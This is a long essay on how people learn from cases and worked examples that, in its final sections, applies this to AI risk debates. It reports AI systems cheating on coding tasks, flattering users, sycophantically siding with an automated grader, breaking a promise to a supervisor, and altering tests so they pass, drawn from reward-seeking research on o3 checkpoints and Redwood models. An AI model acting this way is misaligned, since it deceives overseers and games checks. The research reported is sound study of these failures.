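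The advantage of comparing cases held in two smaller groups. Among accounting students, 14 of the 19 who compared the cases recalled a full example, while only 5 of the 17 who studied them separately did. In an experiment with 50 business students, the researchers scored each recalled example from 0 to 2. Students who compared two cases averaged 1.08, while those who studied two cases separately averaged 0.50, the same as those who read only one.

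The researchers had asked these participants for an example, so the results don't show that comparison makes people think of old cases unprompted. The negotiation is a better test, but it followed the training in the same session, and the consultants had just tried to recall a further case. Pairs in which at least one person had recalled a full example were about twice as likely to agree on a contingent contract, so the recall task may have contributed to the result.

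### Which differences between cases help

If comparison works by removing what two cases don't share, cases with different subjects should work best, because two stories about armies could leave the reader with a lesson about armies. Catrambone and Holyoak's second experiment was a small test of this. Some students read two military stories, some read two about firefighting, and some read one of each. Which pair they read made no difference. Hardly anyone solved the problem before the hint, so an advantage could have gone unnoticed at that stage, but a mixed pair gave no advantage after the hint either.

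Other differences change the answer. In Holyoak and Koh's example, the doctor in the radiation problem has only one source of rays, so he can't send rays from several directions at once, even though the patient, the tumour and the healthy tissue are the same. A burning pan of oil and a burning basket of paper are both small household fires, but water spreads the oil fire and puts out the paper one. Someone who sees the two together has a reason to ask what is burning, which a second story about burning oil would not give them.

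Studies of *interleaving*, or mixing examples of different categories, examine how much such contrasts help. The alternative is blocking, which means showing all the examples of one category before starting the next. In a 2008 experiment by Kornell and Bjork, participants saw six landscapes by each of 12 painters, with six painters' works in blocks and the other six painters' works mixed together. Participants were then better at matching new landscapes to the painters whose works they had seen mixed.

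Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, pooled 238 effect sizes from 59 studies of this kind. On average, interleaving had an advantage of g = 0.42, which would put the average score after interleaved examples above about 66 percent of scores after blocked ones. The advantage was larger for paintings, at 0.67, and smaller for mathematical tasks, at 0.34. For words, blocking was better by 0.39. For tastes and explanatory texts, the average effect was too uncertain to favour either method.

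Carvalho and Goldstone explain these differences by what learners attend to. People notice differences between neighbouring examples from different categories and similarities between neighbouring examples from the same category. Interleaving should therefore help most with categories that are easy to confuse, and Brunmair and Richter found that it did. Blocking should help when the members of a category look unlike one another and the learner has to find what connects them. In an experiment by Carpenter and Mueller, people learned French pronunciation rules better when words that followed the same rule were grouped together.

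Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving had a larger advantage when the members of a category were less alike. This fits the explanation less well, because blocking should be useful in that case. They still regard their results as consistent with the theory overall.

These studies offer little guidance to a teacher who uses written cases. Brunmair and Richter describe a study by Zulkiply and Burt in which mixing case studies of different psychological disorders helped people tell the disorders apart. Dobson found no benefit from mixing a text on the immune system with one on female reproduction, but few readers would confuse those subjects anyway. In all the pooled studies, the final task was also to classify or distinguish examples, so the figure of 0.42 doesn't indicate how often people would think of the right category without being asked to classify anything.

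A learner who hasn't yet found a principle probably needs two cases that look different but share it. A learner who has found the principle but applies it too widely needs a case that looks similar but turns out differently.

### When a single analogy misleads

People who know a subject through only one analogy can't easily tell which features of the analogy to ignore. In 1989, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues described misconceptions that medical students formed by relying on a single analogy. An analogy that helped students at first could later keep them from understanding the subject properly.

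One of their examples compares a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. Inside the fibre, thick and thin protein filaments lie side by side. Tiny heads on the thick filaments grab the thin ones, pull, let go, and grab again further along. The crew illustrates one part of this well, because each rower contributes a little force and together they produce a lot.

But a rowing crew moves the whole boat in one direction, whereas the heads in a muscle pull from both ends of each small unit towards its middle, shortening it. A student who carries over the boat's movement will misunderstand how a muscle contracts. The rowers' timing is also misleading, because they pull together, but the heads work out of step, with some holding on while others let go.

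Spiro and colleagues suggest adding other analogies, including a turnbuckle, a metal sleeve for tightening a cable. A threaded rod goes into each end, and turning the sleeve draws both rods inwards, so the whole device gets shorter. This corrects the idea of movement in one direction. The rods can also go in only so far, a limit that a boat on open water lacks.

A student who has the turnbuckle still needs the crew, because the turnbuckle has nothing like the many separate heads, which the crew illustrates well. The turnbuckle also doesn't correct the rowers' misleading timing. To correct it, the student could picture people hauling in a rope hand over hand, some gripping it while others reach forward.

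### What extra cases cost

Each new analogy has misleading features of its own. A student who knows both the crew and the turnbuckle has to use the crew to think about where the force comes from and the turnbuckle to think about which way the ends move. Beginners are unlikely to work this out for themselves, so a teacher who adds an analogy also has to explain which part of it to use.

Comparison also takes time. The consultants spent about 45 minutes studying the two cases and looking for an example of their own, although those who studied the cases separately took just as long. The time is largely wasted if learners don't relate the second case to the first, as the business students' scores show.

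Comparison can also strengthen a mistake if the cases share a feature that doesn't matter. In all three of Catrambone and Holyoak's cases, the small forces are spread around a target in the middle, and one of the model answers includes the phrase "surrounded the target". A student who compared the cases carefully could wrongly conclude that the forces have to come from all sides, when a doctor could also aim several weak rays at a tumour from different angles on the same side of the body.

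## When solved examples help and when they stop helping

A student can understand a principle and still be unable to carry out the steps a problem requires. Mestre and colleagues' students learned to match physics problems by law but improved no more than the other students at solving them. Teachers usually show the steps in a *worked example*, a problem presented with a step-by-step solution. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) gives one that asks for the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one from a box of three red balls and two white ones, without putting the first ball back.

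- Three of the five balls are red, so the chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
- Four balls remain and two are white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
- The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20, or 3/10.

The *worked-example effect* is the finding that beginners learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided.

### Reading solutions or finding them

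This finding surprised many teachers. In 1959 the mathematics educator Van Engen wrote that the best way to teach children to solve problems was to "give them lots of problems to solve", and many prominent researchers still agreed twenty years later.

The psychologist John Sweller began to doubt it after experiments with number puzzles, described in *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009). Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, a student could multiply (93), subtract (24), multiply (72) and subtract again (3). Students could solve every puzzle by alternating the two moves until they reached the goal. Most solved the puzzles easily, but by the end very few had noticed that the same method worked for all of them.

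In 1985 Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on algebra. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. Chi and colleagues had found a similar difference between physicists and beginners.

The other four experiments compared two ways of teaching Year 9 students to rearrange equations. One group solved all the problems, while the other alternated between studying a worked example and solving a problem. Studying the examples took considerably less time, and the students who had studied them later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Matuschak reports in a set of reading notes, *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples*, that when both groups studied for equally long, the students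 who had studied examples took about half as long on the test and made a fifth as many errors.

These gains appeared only on problems with exactly the same structure as the examples. A student who has studied how to solve a = ag + b for a can also solve m = mk + n for m, because only the letters have changed. An equation such as (a + b)/c = d needs different steps. According to Matuschak, even modest changes to the problems removed the advantage.

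Sweller and Cooper concluded that a beginner has a few schemas, each for a narrow type of equation. They thought students might form general rules only after a lot of practice with a wider range of problems. Their students therefore transferred less than the original comparison of times and errors might suggest, even though the test problems were in the same subject and came soon after the examples.

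### Why searching for a solution gets in the way

One of the equations from these experiments shows how a student might solve a problem and learn little from it. The task is to express a in terms of the other letters:

a = ag + b

A student who doesn't know the method compares the equation with the goal, which is to have a by itself on one side, and looks for a move that brings the two closer. Psychologists call this *means-ends analysis*. Subtracting b from both sides gives a − b = ag, and dividing by g gives:

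(a − b)/g = a

Now a is by itself on the right, but there is still an a on the left, so the student is no better off. Both moves were correct, and each seemed to bring the goal closer. Before trying again, the student has to remember the goal, the original equation and the moves that failed, while choosing and making the next one.

The worked example has only three lines:

a − ag = b

a(1 − g) = b

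a = b/(1 − g)

The method is to collect every term that contains *a*, factor out *a*, and divide. Students may eventually find these steps by trial and error, but may never notice why they worked because they have so much else to keep track of. Students who read the steps don't have to search, so they can use that working memory to see that all the terms with *a* must come together before anyone can isolate it. The same explanation fits the number puzzles, where students who were watching the gap between their current number and the goal had little attention left for the order of their moves.

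Sweller and others developed this idea into *cognitive load theory*, which distinguishes three kinds of demand on working memory. *Intrinsic load* comes from the complexity of the material, relative to what the learner already knows. *Extraneous load* comes from how a teacher presents the material, and contributes nothing to learning. *Germane load* is the effort of forming a schema. According to the theory, a worked example reduces the extraneous load of searching for a solution, which leaves more working memory for germane load.

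### Can anyone measure the load?

Critics object that researchers can't observe these three loads separately, so they can use the theory to explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can say an example reduced extraneous load if students learn more from it, or added some if they learn less, but without an independent measure of load, either explanation only restates the result.

In 1988 Tarmizi and Sweller ran a set of geometry experiments that at first seem to support this complaint. They gave some students six pairs of circle problems, with the first problem in each pair already solved, and had other students solve all the problems themselves. The examples gave no advantage, and the students who had solved everything were faster on the test. Tarmizi and Sweller blamed the layout. The diagram and the explanation were in separate places, so students had to remember a line of text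 while they searched the diagram for the angle it referred to. Tarmizi and Sweller called this the *split-attention effect*.

They then tested their explanation by printing the steps inside the diagram, next to the parts they described. If searching between text and diagram had caused the trouble, the same content should now work. Students did learn more from this version than from solving the problems or from the version with separate text. Ward and Sweller later found the same pattern with high school physics homework on optics. These experiments answer the objection well because the researchers used the theory to predict a result before they had it.

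Later predictions from cognitive load theory needed more adjustment. Hearing the text read aloud should also spare students from searching the page, and in 1995 Mousavi, Low and Sweller found that students who heard the explanations solved the test problems faster. Aditomo, however, counts this study as a failure because the students didn't learn more by the measure he used. In 1997, Jeung, Chandler and Sweller found that speech hardly helped when the diagram had many labels, but helped again when the part under discussion flashed on the screen. Cognitive load can explain this too, since listeners had to search a crowded diagram for the right part. But this explanation adds a condition to the earlier one, that students can easily find the part being described.

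Researchers have also tried to measure load directly. In 1992 Paas asked learners to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale, and others have given learners a second task, such as responding to a tone, to see how much they slow down. Students who study examples often report no more effort than those who solve problems, or less, and still do better on the test. But a rating of eight could reflect effort spent searching for a solution or effort spent understanding it. The evidence that needless searching interferes with learning is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that anyone can divide a learner's effort into three separate loads.

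### How large the effect is, and how far it reaches

The best current estimate for mathematics comes from Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. They combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies, which ranged from primary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48 in favour of worked examples, so the average student who studied examples would do better than about 68 percent of those in the comparison groups. The effect was medium-sized whether teachers used the examples to introduce a skill or to practise it.

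How much solved examples help depends on what the comparison group does. In many experiments, that group solves problems with no help, which is less support than students get in most classrooms. When the comparison group uses a computer tutor that gives feedback along the way, some studies have found equal learning, but the students with examples finished much sooner. Part of the worked-example effect therefore seems to come from guidance in general, which examples provide in less time.

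An average over 181 effect sizes also doesn't show whether students can handle problems that differ from the examples. The studies in Aditomo's review had mixed results on this. In Paas's 1992 study, technical school students who learned about averages from examples did better on both similar and altered problems. Mwangi and Sweller gave third and fourth graders examples of word problems that used "more than" and "less than". Ten days later, these children did no better than children who had solved the problems themselves, even though the test problems had the same structure.

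Aditomo examined eleven studies of mathematics to assess Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's claim that teaching with minimal guidance generally leads to poorer learning. He found little support for such a strong claim. Most of the studies tested students right after the lesson, in the same place and format, on problems similar to those they had studied.

The choice of examples has some effect on how well students handle new kinds of problems. In 1994 Paas and van Merriënboer taught geometry to four groups of technical school students. Two groups studied six solved problems, and two tried to solve the problems themselves. In each pair, one group had only problems about the length of a line, while the other also had problems about plotting coordinates. The test required students to combine the steps in new ways. Students who had studied examples did better overall and gained more from the variety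 than those who had tried to solve the problems. This fits cognitive load theory, since variety makes a lesson harder, and students who are already searching for solutions have little capacity left to benefit from it.

Reed and Bolstad tested a similar idea in 1991 with problems about people who work at different speeds. All the problems used one equation:

(rate₁ × time₁) + (rate₂ × time₂) = tasks completed

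A student can put the numbers from a simple problem straight into the equation, but in a complex problem has to work some of them out first, for instance when one person works longer than the other. Students who studied one example of each kind did better on the eight test problems than every other group, including those who had a single example and a written procedure. Gick and Holyoak had similarly found that stating the principle helped little when people had one story but a lot when they had two.

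Quilici and Mayer (1996) varied the stories in examples that taught students to choose between statistical tests, such as a t test, which compares two averages, and a correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For some students, all the examples of a test had nearly the same story. For others, the stories differed within each test and recurred across tests, so the story didn't indicate which test to use. Students who saw the varied stories were more likely to sort new problems by the test they required. Students whose stories matched the tests sorted no better than students who had seen no examples. In a second experiment, students with varied stories were also better at choosing the right test for a new problem.

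Ross had suggested nearly the opposite in 1989. He thought teachers could help beginners by giving all problems of one type the same kind of story, such as mixing lemonade, and then gradually phasing it out. Quilici and Mayer's students never got the second step, so the proposal may still work, but their results are a reason not to stop after the first.

Another method is to make the parts of a solution stand out. Catrambone grouped the steps of worked examples by their purpose and labelled each group. In an early experiment with Holyoak, this improved performance on only one of four unfamiliar problems, but in many later studies, students given labelled steps were consistently better at solving new problems. The wording of the label mattered less than its presence, and leaving a gap between the groups worked just as well. Catrambone argues that when students see several steps set apart,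 they ask themselves why those steps belong together.

### Explaining the steps to oneself

Worked examples rarely explain every step. In the example with the red and white balls, a reader has to work out why the second fraction has a 4 at the bottom when the first has a 5. In 1989 Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked students to think aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later did well at solving problems had often supplied the missing reasons themselves, which psychologists call *self-explanation*.

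Asking all students to explain the steps has had disappointing results. Three of the studies in Aditomo's review tried it. Mwangi and Sweller's schoolchildren gained nothing from explaining the examples, and neither did the university students learning probability in Große and Renkl's study. In the study by Gerjets, Scheiter and Catrambone, also on probability, students who got the prompts did worse than those who only had the examples. Across all the studies Barbieri and colleagues collected, worked examples had a smaller effect when they came with prompts to self-explain. On average the prompts didn't add anything, though students who got them could still have learned more than students without examples.

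One reason for the conflict is that the 1989 study did not assign anyone to explain. It compared students who turned out to be good at solving problems with students who turned out not to be, and the good ones may have explained more because they already understood more. If so, asking weaker students to explain doesn't give them the knowledge they need to do so.

Spontaneous explanations also come at a useful moment, because readers stop to explain when they notice a gap. A prompt comes at a step someone else has picked. Students who find that step obvious waste time explaining it, while those who find it baffling have to search for an explanation, which takes up the working memory that the example was supposed to free.

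The quality of the prompt probably matters too. Catrambone and Holyoak's students compared stories much better when the questions were specific, and "Explain this step" is closer to a general question. The studies with prompts in Barbieri and colleagues' collection may also have differed from the others in another way, such as using examples with mistakes more often, so the average can't show that the prompts themselves caused the worse results.

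### Examples that contain a mistake

Suppose a student calculates the chance of drawing red and then white as 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25. This would be right if the first ball went back in the box. A teacher can show the class this solution and ask what is wrong with it. In principle, such an *erroneous example* could help students notice that only four balls are left for the second draw, a detail they skim over in the correct version.

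Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found that erroneous examples had a reliable but weak benefit (g = 0.136). An effect of that size would put the average student with erroneous examples above about 55 percent of students in the comparison groups. It can't be compared directly with Barbieri and colleagues' figure of 0.48 for ordinary examples, because some of the comparison students solved problems but others studied correct examples, which are much harder to beat.

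Barbieri and colleagues give a more direct comparison. In their collection, studies that used only correct examples had larger effects than studies that used any incorrect ones. A beginner who doesn't yet know the right method may not spot the mistake, and could even remember it as the method.

Alemdag and colleagues found that students learned more from erroneous examples when they were given an explanation of the error, or prompted to explain it themselves, than when they got neither. This is compatible with the poor results for prompts with correct examples, because a student can imitate a correct solution without explaining it. A student who sees 6/25 and doesn't work out why it is wrong has learned nothing that would help with the next problem. Prompts with erroneous examples also focus on one specific step, where the student already knows there is something to find.

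### When guidance gets in the way

A worked example saves beginners from having to search for a solution. Students who already know the method can solve the problem unaided, so the example repeats what they know, and they have to check each line against their own way of doing it. The *expertise reversal effect* is the finding that help which benefits beginners benefits experienced learners less, or harms them. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe the evidence that worked examples help beginners as overwhelming, but they also treat this limit as well established.

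The psychologist Ayres studied it in 2006 with 13-year-olds who were learning to simplify expressions such as:

5(3x − 4) − 2(4x)

A practised student can write 15x − 20 − 8x straight away and then simplify it to 7x − 20. Ayres made examples that showed only one small step at a time. In his first experiment, students who used them made fewer errors. In his second, they didn't help students who knew little algebra, and students who knew more made more errors with them than without. Both groups were in the same school year, so these examples can start causing errors without years of extra experience.

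Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505), while students with more prior knowledge learned more with less support (d = 0.428). Effects of this size mean that the average beginner with a lot of support would do better than about 69 percent of beginners with little, and the average more advanced student with little support would do better than about 67 percent of those with a lot.

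On average, then, support sets experienced learners back nearly as much as it helps beginners. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools. "Support" also covers more than worked examples, so the figures don't directly estimate how having to study solutions affects experienced students.

Cognitive load may not be the only cause. The report also mentions motivation, since beginners may feel more competent with a teacher's help, while students who know the subject may feel that the same help takes away their freedom. Scores alone don't separate the two causes, because a bored student and an overloaded one can get the same score. Cognitive load better explains why a small change in layout can matter, but motivation could easily add to the effect.

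Atkinson and colleagues connect the change to the stages of learning a skill, following a model by Anderson, Fincham and Douglass. People begin by copying an example they remember or have in front of them, then form rules they can state in words. With practice, they become fast and no longer need to recite the rules. After enough problems, they can often recall a solution outright. Examples help most while students are copying and beginning to form rules, but students have to solve problems to become fast.

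Nobody can tell a teacher exactly when to switch from worked examples to unaided problems, because knowledge and support both vary by degree. A few questions at the start of a lesson are a better guide than the students' age or the name of the course. The answers show which students can't define the basic terms, and so need the worked example, and which can already solve the problem without it.

### Trying the problem before the lesson

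The strongest challenge to all this comes from researchers who agree that beginners need instruction but think it should come after they have tried a problem themselves. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, explain the idea with a lesson on standard deviation. Teachers usually explain the concept and the formula, then set problems. In *productive failure*, students first try to invent their own measure. They almost always fail, and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the standard one.

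An invented example shows what students might gain from failing. Suppose two basketball players have these scores in five games:

- Player A: 2, 10, 10, 10, 18
- Player B: 2, 2, 10, 18, 18

Students have to decide which of two players scores more consistently. Player A is obviously steadier, but both players average 10 points. Some students subtract each player's lowest score from the highest, which gives 16 for both. Others add up the differences from the average, which gives zero for both because the negative differences cancel the positive ones.

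The teacher now shows them the formula for standard deviation. Squaring the differences stops them from cancelling, and using every game, not just the best and worst, distinguishes the two players. The standard deviation is about 5.1 for player A and 7.2 for player B. A student who was only given the formula could calculate the same figures without asking why it contains squares.

Kapur and a colleague pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies that compared students who tried problems before instruction with students who had instruction first. Those who tried problems first scored higher on tests of concepts and transfer (g = 0.36, confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), which would put their average above about 64 percent of the other group's scores. The estimates reached 0.58 when lessons closely followed the principles of productive failure. The order made no difference on tests of procedure,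 such as calculating a standard deviation correctly (g = −0.03).

The advantage of trying the problem first grew with age. Children in second to fifth grade did very slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they know too little to produce attempts that a teacher can use. Instruction first also had a small advantage for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment. Students often can't tell that their experimental design has failed, as they can when they get zero for both basketball players.

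Kapur and his colleague also tried to correct for unpublished results, which raised their estimate from 0.36 to 0.87. This is strange, because such corrections usually make an effect smaller. Their method uses only statistically significant results and can overestimate the average effect when true effects vary between studies, as they do here, so the original 0.36 is the safer figure.

A more serious question is what produced the benefit. In about half of the comparisons, the researchers changed only the order of the two parts. In the rest, the groups could also differ in other ways, such as who taught them. The productive failure lessons in this second set also followed the method's principles much more closely, averaging 77 percent compared with 32 percent in the strict experiments. Group work and a teacher who discusses the students' own solutions were among the best predictors of a large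 effect. Teachers could do some of this whichever part came first, so part of the benefit may come from a richer lesson instead of from the early failure. Supporters of productive failure can reply that a teacher can't discuss students' attempts until they have made some, and that a strict experiment leaves out much of what makes the method work.

Most of the comparisons were in mathematics and physics, many of them on a few topics such as variance. Few studies recorded how many students failed. Ashman and colleagues found some evidence that the advantage shrinks as the material becomes more complex, as cognitive load theory predicts.

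The two bodies of research conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Most studies of worked examples compare them with solving problems with little or no help. In studies of productive failure, everyone gets a full explanation, and only the timing differs. Worked examples are better for beginners who have to learn a procedure quickly and use it on similar problems, especially when nobody will be there afterwards to explain. Trying the problem first works better for older students who need to understand why a method works and have a teacher to build on their attempts. Young children and students with very little relevant knowledge should probably have the instruction first.

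Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021), in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, had some students attempt a problem before a lesson, while others watched another student attempt it and fail. Those who watched the whole attempt learned more from the lesson than those who had tried the problem themselves. Watchers with more prior knowledge also gained more understanding from the lesson, but prior knowledge made no difference among students who had tried the problem. People solving a problem may have little attention left for what they already know about it.

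## What changes when the experts disagree

The researchers who studied sorting, reminding and solved examples knew the right answers to their problems. Nobody has such answers for AI risk, which suggests an objection to applying the findings there:

- Chi and colleagues defined deep structure as the law that solves a problem.
- Physics has such laws, and people can check the answers they lead to.
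- Nobody can check a claim about a future AI catastrophe in this way.
- A newcomer who learns to group cases of AI risk as insiders do may therefore be learning the insiders' habits, and not the truth.

The claims about physics are right. Professors don't always group problems the same way, but they can work out an answer and discover that they picked the wrong law. For example, a falling block compresses a spring by the same distance however a student sorts the problem.

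A recent dispute shows how experts sort cases without such a check. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more powerful than people would kill us all. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems behaving badly. One chatbot regularly cheated on coding tasks, another made wildly antisemitic remarks, and a third began to flatter its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares see these cases as signs of drives alien to human beings, while Barnett and his colleagues see them as distinctly human, since people also cheat, hate and flatter. Both sides know the subject well, but neither can work out an answer that would show which reading is right.

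### Learning a group's way of seeing

Physicists learn habits too, although the objection treats habits and truth as alternatives. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes this learning in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physics students often read a chapter, feel they understand it perfectly, and then can't solve the problems at the end. They usually get past this by finding a way to see the new problem as similar to one they have already met.

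Kuhn calls the solved problems that a scientific community shares its *exemplars*. He argues that students learn things about nature from them that they couldn't learn from the laws alone. Newton's second law, f = ma, takes a different form in each kind of problem. For a falling object it becomes:

mg = m(d²s/dt²)

For a pendulum of length l it becomes:

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)

Here s is the distance fallen, θ is the angle of the string, and the terms in brackets are accelerations. A student who knows only f = ma can't get the pendulum equation from it without first learning which forces and accelerations to look for.

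Scientists also make discoveries by seeing one problem as similar to another. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on a second slope, and he came to see a pendulum bob the same way. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many small bobs joined together. If the bobs separated in mid-swing, each would rise on its own, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to the particles of water leaving a tank.

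For a small hole, Bernoulli's approach implies that the water leaves fast enough to rise back to the level of the surface. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and the surface is 0.8 metres above the hole, the water leaves at √(2 × 10 × 0.8), or 4 metres per second. A pendulum bob that has swung down through 0.8 metres moves at the same speed.

All three men used the same law, which people at the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn points out that these words mean very little to someone who doesn't know the problems. Gick and Holyoak's participants also gained little from a stated principle when they had read only one story.

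The physicists Chi and colleagues studied could name the law that made two problems alike, but Kuhn thinks people often group situations without being able to say fully how they are similar. *Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory* presents his early work as a forerunner of schema research but finds his idea of exemplars ambiguous. According to *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, many historians and philosophers of science think his general picture of science is wrong. His account of how students learn doesn't depend on all of that picture, and it fits the experiments fairly well.

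If Kuhn is right, teaching newcomers to see as insiders do doesn't discredit a field. Physics students acquire what he calls a "time-tested and group-licensed way of seeing", and "time-tested" is the important part. A physicist who couldn't recognise the track of an electron would soon fail at nuclear physics. Anyone can check a prediction of how high a jet of water will rise by pointing one upwards. Over generations, scientists have dropped the comparisons that failed such tests and taught the others to their students.

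People who study AI risk also teach newcomers through shared cases and revise their ideas, but they have had no chance to find out which ways of grouping cases lead to correct forecasts of catastrophe. The objection is therefore better put as one about the lack of testing. Insiders may have learned to see real patterns, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they have.

Even well-tested groupings change. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and moon as planets and the earth as something else. Kuhn thought that newcomers to a field accept a new view especially easily because they haven't yet acquired either side's vocabulary and commitments. This makes them useful to a field whose experts are mistaken, but also easier to persuade of a new view that is wrong.

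### When experience makes judgment reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out whose trained judgment deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, although at first they can't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

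Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about 15 years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task itself is impossible, because large historical changes depend on too many small events.

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. AI researchers can make a milder version of this mistake. If they expect a system to misbehave, they may write a test scenario that gives it few other options, then take the misbehavior as confirmation.

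Confidence is no guide either. According to Kahneman and Klein, people become confident when their information fits together well, even if all of it is weak. Someone who knows ten stories about machines that follow orders too literally may feel much surer than someone who knows one, even if all ten are invented with the same plot and so add nothing to the evidence.

Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. For instance, financial analysts may be good at judging how well a company will sell its products but not at judging whether its shares are too cheap. AI researchers could be in a similar position. They see within days whether a new training method works, so they can learn to predict such results. They get no comparable feedback on forecasts of catastrophe, and if the worst forecasts are right, that feedback would come too late to learn from.

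A forecasting tournament in 2022 tested whether skill at short-term questions can substitute for the missing feedback. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups debated for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

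By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 percent and the specialists 24.6 percent.

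So far, we can't tell from the short-term results whose long-term forecasts of catastrophe to believe. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a long-term disaster was. A person can also be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more for evidence that supports their own side as the risk of being proved wrong falls. They cite their finding that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Someone could reasonably expect little harm at first and a great deal later, however, so this pattern doesn't show that the worried were wrong.

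### What researchers can check now

Most arguments for catastrophe include a claim about how training works, and researchers can now test some of these claims on real systems. The idea that nobody can check anything about AI risk is therefore the weakest part of the objection.

A system can learn to do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that earned points in a video game by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told the difference from its score during training.

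Højmark and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*. An automatic grader scores the model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they and the users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave identically.

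Little and McDaniel distinguished memorisers from rule-finders by using a new word that the two groups classified differently. Højmark and colleagues used a similar method with models, making the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's.

They started with a matter of style. Programmers can build a list in the Python language with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension, and neither is better in general. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated:

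grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (share of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Documents about only the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a model that tries to please users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. Later versions therefore became more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general.

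The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
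| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time even before it read any documents. Its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended largely on what the grader rewarded.

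Højmark and colleagues couldn't check their results for o3 against a known answer, because nobody knows what such a model really aims for. So they trained three copies of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role badly, which is plausible, but they reached that explanation after seeing the result.

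Two models from the safety organisation Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood's training had led them to cheat on coding tests by altering the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood already had the impression that the first had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

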